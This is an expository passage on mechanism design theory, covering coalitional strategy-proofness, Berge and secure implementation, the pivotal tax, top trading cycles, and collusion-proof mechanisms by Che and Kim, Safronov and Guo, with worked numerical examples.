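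With three or more agents, a designer who expects Nash equilibrium can avoid such conflicts because she can identify a lone dissenter. But in a Berge equilibrium, all agents but one may have changed their messages. If two of three agents send the same report and the third sends a different one, the designer cannot tell whether the third deviated or the other two did.

If all strict rankings are possible, a rule that selects only weakly Pareto optimal outcomes can be implemented in Berge equilibrium only if it is dictatorial, for any number of agents. Hurwicz and Schmeidler's theorem gives the same result for Nash equilibrium, but only for two agents.

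A designer can implement more rules in more restricted settings. If people in a matching market always prefer any partner to staying single, the designer can implement the rule that selects the stable matchings. The function in the three-agent example also meets the paper's necessary and sufficient conditions for Berge implementation. If the agents' messages indicate different states, the designer can choose outcome a, which no agent prefers to the outcome prescribed for the state his own message indicates.

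## Group misreporting under private information

In most of the mechanisms so far, the agents knew one another's preferences, so the designer could check one agent's report against another's. Suppose instead that each agent knows and reports only his own preferences, and the designer applies her social choice function to the reports. No agent can expose another's lie, so the function itself must give each agent a reason to be honest. It is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent. Even under a strategy-proof function, however, agents can sometimes gain by lying together.

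### A tax that two liars can avoid

The pivotal tax is a well-known way to make honest reporting a dominant strategy when agents can pay money. Suppose agents 1 and 2 would each pay up to 3 for a public project, and agent 3 would pay up to 10 to prevent it. Each agent reports his value, and the designer builds the project if the reports add up to more than zero. An agent whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes the others, as measured by their reports.

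| Reports of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Project | Taxes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, −10 | −4 | No | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, −6 |
| 11, 3, −10 | 4 | Yes | 7, 0, 0 | −4, 3, −10 |
| 11, 11, −10 | 12 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, −10 |

If agent 1 alone reports 11, he gets the project but pays 7 for something he values at 3. If agents 1 and 2 both report 11, neither report alone changes the decision, because the other already outweighs agent 3's. They get the project and pay nothing, although agent 3 loses more from it than they gain together.

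The two liars only need to know that they both want the project. They can then report very large values without knowing exactly how much agent 3 dislikes it. Their agreement is self-enforcing. If agent 2 reports 11, agent 1 gets 3 whether he reports 11 or 3, so he has no reason to break his promise.

*The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) discusses a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont which implies that other taxes do no better if the two liars can also pay each other. Honesty is dominant only if each agent takes the others' interests into account. What he receives if the project goes ahead must therefore differ from what he receives if it does not by the sum of the others' reported values. Otherwise, his payment can depend only on the others' reports.

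The designer can prevent agents 1 and 2 from raising their combined payment only if agent 1's payment does not depend on agent 2's report, both when the project is built and when it is not. But the difference between agent 1's payments under the two decisions must include agent 2's reported value, so the designer cannot meet both requirements.

### When monotonicity protects against group lies

Write a state as θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ), where θᵢ describes agent i's preferences, and suppose that every combination of the agents' possible preferences can occur. A social choice function f is coalitionally strategy-proof if no group can lie so that all its members gain. For every state θ, every coalition C and every false report θ′_C by its members, some agent i in C must have

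uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′_C, θ₋C), θ).

Honest reporting is then a strong equilibrium in every state. Agents do not need to know one another's preferences, because the condition holds whatever agents outside the coalition report.

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a monotonic SCF has this property if the set of possible preferences is "rich". To define this, say that b overtakes a for an agent when the state changes from θ to θ′ if he finds a at least as good as b in θ and b at least as good as a in θ′, with at least one preference strict. The domain is rich if, whenever b overtakes a for nobody, there is a possible state θ″ such that, for every agent i,

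Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ″) and Lᵢ(b, θ′) ⊆ Lᵢ(b, θ″).

In other words, a has not fallen in anyone's ranking compared with θ, and b has not fallen in anyone's compared with θ′. If all rankings are possible, the domain is rich, because we can move a and b to the top of every ranking in a suitable order.

Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof of the theorem. Suppose the true state is θ, where f prescribes a, but a coalition's lie makes it look like θ′, where f prescribes b. Suppose also that every member of the coalition prefers b to a.

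1. From θ to θ′, b does not overtake a for any member, because all of them already strictly prefer b in θ. It does not overtake a for anyone else either, because the other agents report the same preferences in both states.
2. Since the domain is rich, there is a state θ″ in which a has not fallen since θ and b has not fallen since θ′.
3. Monotonicity then requires f to prescribe both a and b in θ″, which is impossible for a social choice function.

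The function in the three-agent example is monotonic, yet in state S all three agents would gain by reporting the preferences they have in state T. This does not contradict the theorem, because there are only two possible states. Suppose there could also be a state in which agent 1 had his ranking from S and agent 2 had his from T. In that state, *a* would not have fallen in anyone's ranking compared with S, and *b* would not have fallen compared with T, so monotonicity would require the function to choose both *a* and *b*. The function is monotonic only because this combination of rankings cannot occur.

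The pivotal tax falls outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that its domain is not rich. The domain contains only quasi-linear preferences, under which the project is worth the same amount of money to an agent however much money he has. When agents 1 and 2 report 11 instead of 3, richness would require a state θ″ in which they would pay no more than 3 to get the project but demand at least 11 to give it up. Such preferences are possible in general, but not under quasi-linearity.

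Dasgupta and colleagues show that single-peaked preferences, like those over tax rates in the earlier median example, form a rich domain. They show the same for the usual preferences in exchange economies, where people always want more goods and prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. *Monotonicity Implies Strategy-Proofness for Correspondences* extends the result to rules that accept several outcomes, though only for a generalized form of strategy-proofness. Its examples show that stronger forms can easily fail.

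### Why unrestricted preferences lead to a dictator

The theorem is of little use to a designer when all strict rankings are possible and f can select at least three outcomes, because only dictatorial functions are then monotonic. These are the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The following argument for this result simplifies one by Dasgupta and colleagues and ignores outcomes that f never selects.

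On this domain, every strategy-proof function is monotonic. If one agent's ranking changes and the outcome changes from a to c, he must have preferred a to c before and must prefer c to a afterwards, so a has fallen below c in his ranking. Otherwise he would have had a reason to lie. The rest of the argument therefore applies to both strategy-proof and monotonic functions.

1. f never selects c when everyone prefers a. If it did, it would still select c after a moved to the top of every ranking, because c would not have fallen. But f selects a in some state, so by monotonicity it must select a whenever everyone ranks a first.
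2. To compare a and b, move both to the top of every ranking without changing which of them each agent prefers. By step 1, f must select one of the two. Monotonicity implies that the result depends only on how the agents rank a against b.
3. These comparisons cannot form a cycle. If three outcomes move to the top of every ranking, f selects one of them, and that outcome also wins its comparison with each of the other two. The comparisons therefore produce a collective ranking, and f always selects the outcome at the top.
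4. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair separately must always follow one agent's ranking. That agent is a dictator.

The result changes if the designer can rule out some rankings. In the tax-rate example, no agent ranks the middle of three rates last, so the comparisons in step 2 are not always possible. The median rule is not dictatorial. It is monotonic and, since the domain is rich, also coalitionally strategy-proof. Majority rule has the same properties when an odd number of agents with strict preferences choose between two outcomes.

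But a restricted domain does not guarantee an attractive function. Maskin and Sjostrom note that in a two-person exchange economy, a Pareto optimal and strategy-proof function must be dictatorial. With three or more people, non-dictatorial functions exist, but Maskin and Sjostrom do not find them very attractive.

### How a group can return to honesty

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, agents may settle on a bad equilibrium in which several of them lie. Bochet and Tumennasan report an experiment by Timothy Cason and colleagues that compared two strategy-proof rules, only one of which had bad Nash equilibria. Under that rule, participants chose their dominant strategies barely half the time and got stuck at the bad equilibria. They chose their dominant strategies much more often under the other rule.

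In 2007, Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato proposed a stricter goal called secure implementation. It requires a dominant-strategy equilibrium with the prescribed outcome and no Nash equilibrium with any other outcome. Many useful rules fail this test, including the rule that selects the median of the agents' reported favorite points. Suppose three agents' favorite points on a line from 0 to 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, but all three report 0.1. The rule then selects 0.1 instead of 0.2, and this is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can change the outcome alone. However, agents 2 and 3 would both gain by reporting honestly together.

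Bochet and Tumennasan therefore study coalitional secure implementation. In every state, the mechanism must have a profile of dominant strategies that is also a strong equilibrium and yields the prescribed outcome. Every other strong equilibrium in each state must yield that state's prescribed outcome too. They use the stricter version of strong equilibrium, in which indifferent agents also join deviations.

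In settings where each agent has strict preferences over what he himself receives, a designer who simply asks for preferences can achieve this exactly when her function satisfies two conditions:

- it is strategy-proof
- it is non-bossy, so an agent cannot change what others receive without changing what he receives himself.

Bad equilibria disappear because some group of liars would gain by becoming honest together. Suppose lies have produced the wrong outcome. The outcome would change if all the liars told the truth, so take the smallest group of them whose honesty would be enough to change it. If all but one member of this group became honest, the outcome would stay the same. When the last member also becomes honest, strategy-proofness implies that he cannot lose, and non-bossiness implies that what he receives must change. Since his preferences are strict, he gains. Any member could be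 the last, so they all gain.

The top trading cycles procedure for allocating houses is an example. Each agent points to the owner of his favorite remaining house, agents who form a cycle trade, and the procedure continues with everyone else. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own houses h₁, h₂ and h₃:

| | True ranking | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | h₂, h₁, h₃ | h₁ is best |
| Agent 2 | h₁, h₃, h₂ | h₃ is best |
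| Agent 3 | h₂ is best | none |

If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 swap houses. If agents 1 and 2 both lie, agent 1 keeps his own house while agents 2 and 3 swap. If only one of the liars switches to telling the truth, the result stays the same. But if both do, each gets his favorite house. Agent 3 prefers that they both lie, since he then gets his favorite house.

Returning to honesty is a fairly simple deviation to arrange because each member only needs to use his dominant strategy. It is also safe from further deviations. With strict preferences, the two conditions together imply coalitional strategy-proofness, so nobody in the group can gain by lying again. Bochet and Tumennasan conclude that the result still holds if coalition-proof equilibrium replaces strong equilibrium.

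When agents can be indifferent between items, a function can be strategy-proof and non-bossy without being coalitionally strategy-proof in the stricter sense used here. Suppose the designer gives items a, b and c to agents 1, 2 and 3, respectively, if agent 1 likes a at least as much as b and prefers b to c. If he strictly prefers b to a, she gives b to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3. An agent 1 who is indifferent between a and b can claim to prefer b, which leaves him no worse off and helps agent 2 if agent 2 prefers c to b.

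Auctions can fail because losing bids affect the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6, but bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids 12. Bidder 2 gets the item for nothing, and bidder 1 would have to pay 12 to win it. No joint change of bids can help bidder 1 without harming bidder 2, so this is a strong equilibrium, even though the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Honest bidding isn't a strong equilibrium in this sense, because bidder 2 could bid less and lower the price bidder 1 pays without harming himself.

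### What colluding agents know about one another

When the members of a coalition can pay each other, a plan to misreport together may succeed even if one of them would lose without a payment. But they may have to bargain without knowing one another's preferences. In 1997 and 2000, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modeled this bargaining as a side contract. A third party who does not know the agents' preferences asks them for private reports, then coordinates what they tell the designer and what they pay each other. The agents may lie to the third party too, so the third party faces the same information problem as the designer.

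Che and Kim (2006) generalized this approach in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*. By contrast, Safronov (*Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*) and Guo (*Coalition-Proof Mechanisms Under Correlated Information*) consider groups that pool all their information. In the following table, an agent's "type" is their private information, and types are uncorrelated if one agent's type gives no information about another's.

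| | Who can collude | What members know about one another | What the designer can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Martimort | Both agents | Only what the side contract induces them to reveal | Her best payoff without collusion if types are uncorrelated, but less if they are correlated |
| Che and Kim | All agents, or in some cases a smaller group | Only what the side contract induces them to reveal | Any payoff possible without collusion if types are uncorrelated, and usually also with correlated types and more than two agents |
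| Safronov | Any group | Everything | The efficient outcome if types are uncorrelated |
| Guo's ambiguous mechanisms | Any group | Everything | The efficient outcome for almost all distributions of types, if agents judge uncertain rules by the worst case |

This work generally aims only for partial implementation. An efficient outcome here maximizes the sum of the agents' payoffs.

### Selling the firm to the coalition

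Che and Kim illustrate their approach with a buyer who needs a good from one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only he knows it. The buyer values the good at more than 2. Without collusion, she can hold an auction in which the lower bidder supplies the good and receives the higher bid. The suppliers bid their true costs, and she pays 2/3 on average, the lowest average price she can achieve.

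Colluding suppliers can first compete privately for the right to bid unopposed. The loser then bids 1 in the official auction, so the buyer pays 1.

To prevent this, the buyer can pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder the lower bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier receives 0.6 and earns 0.3, and the other keeps about 0.07.

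The buyer pays 2/3 in total whatever the suppliers agree to, and the cheaper supplier already does the job, so the suppliers cannot increase their joint profit. Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the coalition, because its members receive whatever is left after the designer's fixed payoff.

The method also works when the designer's best mechanism is inefficient. Che and Kim keep her decision rule and each agent's expected payment for every report he might make, but rearrange the actual payments so that her payoff is constant. The agents still want to take part and report honestly because their expected payoffs have not changed. If they collude, she receives the same payoff.

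To switch to the efficient outcome and keep the extra gains, the coalition would have to reward its own members for revealing their types. Suppose the designer's best mechanism creates a total gain of 15, of which she keeps 10 and the agents get 5. The efficient outcome would create 17, but the agents would need at least 8 to reveal their types. After paying the designer 10, the coalition would have only 7 left. If the coalition could have paid its members enough, the designer could have used the same arrangement to earn more than 10.

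Che and Kim prove that the method works for any payoff the designer could achieve without collusion, if all agents are risk-neutral and their types are uncorrelated. The result guarantees only the designer's payoff, so a coalition may still change the outcome in some states if this leaves her payoff the same.

Correlated types make the payments harder to design, since each agent's type affects what he expects the others to report. With two agents and two types each, the designer must choose eight payments to meet 12 conditions. With a third agent who has three types, she can choose 36 payments to meet 29 conditions. These counts alone do not prove that a solution exists, but Che and Kim show that one almost always does with four or more agents, or with three if at least one has more than two possible types. The designer can then typically achieve the efficient outcome and keep all the gains,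 even if the agents collude.

A smaller coalition may profit at the expense of other agents rather than the designer. If types are uncorrelated and the designer knows that two particular agents belong to the coalition, she can make those two bear the effects of its lies on her payoff. This protects her from any coalition that includes both. But the original mechanism must give every agent a reason to take part and report honestly even if he knew all the others' types. Otherwise, the coalition's lies might lead outsiders to lie or refuse to participate.

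Che and Kim also assume that agents decide separately whether to participate, before they can collude, and cannot withdraw later. The suppliers would sometimes like to withdraw. For example, if their costs are 0.6 and 0.9, the bids are 0.7 and 0.8, so the higher bidder receives 2/3 from the buyer but must pay 0.7 to the other supplier. The mechanism offers no protection if suppliers can refuse such losses or agree in advance to boycott the auction.

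### Compensating outsiders in pairs

Safronov studies a designer, such as a mayor choosing where to build a nursery, who wants the efficient outcome. In standard mechanisms, each agent receives a payment equal to the total effect of his report on everyone else. This gives each agent a reason to report honestly when acting alone, but members of a group can still gain by misreporting to influence one another's payments.

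In Safronov's mechanism, each pair of agents compensate each other for how their reports affect the other. An honest agent can then expect the same payoff whatever the others report. Since payments among the agents add up to zero, a group facing honest outsiders receives the total payoff of all agents minus a fixed amount. Honest reports maximize the total, so the group cannot gain by lying.

In the project example, suppose the project is certain to cost agent 3 exactly 10. If agents 1 and 2 exaggerated their values to get it, they would gain 6 from the project but owe agent 3 an additional 10. Under the pivotal tax, by contrast, their joint lie harms agent 3 and costs them nothing.

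Safronov's approach protects against groups whose members know one another's types and can pay one another, whereas Che and Kim's method relies on members having to persuade one another to tell the truth. But Safronov assumes that types are uncorrelated and that each agent's value depends only on his own type. Under these assumptions, efficiency and balanced payments can conflict with voluntary participation, even without collusion.

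### Keeping the payment rule uncertain

Guo allows correlated types and requires that all agents expect to benefit from taking part and that payments among agents balance. With ordinary mechanisms, these requirements substantially restrict how types may be correlated, especially if many different groups can form.

The designer can do much better with an ambiguous mechanism. She commits to one payment rule but tells the agents only that it is one of several. Guo assumes that agents judge each option by its lowest expected payoff under any of these rules. The designer chooses the rules so that honest agents expect the same payoff under all of them, while liars would lose under at least one.

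For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 can collude but agent 3 cannot join them. Together, agents 1 and 2 have type x or y with equal probability, and agent 3 has type H or L. If the pair has type x, H and L are equally likely. If it has type y, H is three times as likely as L. The designer adds the following payments from agent 3 to the pair to her usual mechanism, where a negative amount means that the pair pays agent 3:

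| | Agent 3 reports H | Agent 3 reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair reports x** | 3 | −3 |
| **Pair reports y** | −2 | 6 |

A second possible rule reverses the direction of every payment. An honest pair expects these payments to average zero under either rule. But if the pair reports x when its type is y, it expects to gain 1.5 under the first rule and lose 1.5 under the second. If it reports y when its type is x, the expected gain and loss are each 2. Agent 3 also expects zero if he is honest and a loss under one of the rules if he lies. The designer can multiply all the payments by a number large enough that the possible loss outweighs any gain from lying. Agents 1 and 2 cannot insure each other against this risk, because payments between them do not change their total.

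The method requires a group to have different beliefs about outsiders for each of its types. If two types led to the same beliefs, any payments that averaged zero for one would also average zero for the other. Guo proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for implementing every efficient function with an ambiguous mechanism. The condition covers every coalition except the group of all agents, which cannot gain by lying because the outcome is efficient and the payments balance. The condition holds for almost all distributions of types.

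But the result depends heavily on how agents respond to uncertainty. In the example, a pair that thought both rules equally likely would expect the gains and losses from lying to cancel out, so the extra payments would not deter it. A pair that guessed which rule the designer had chosen might even have a stronger reason to lie.
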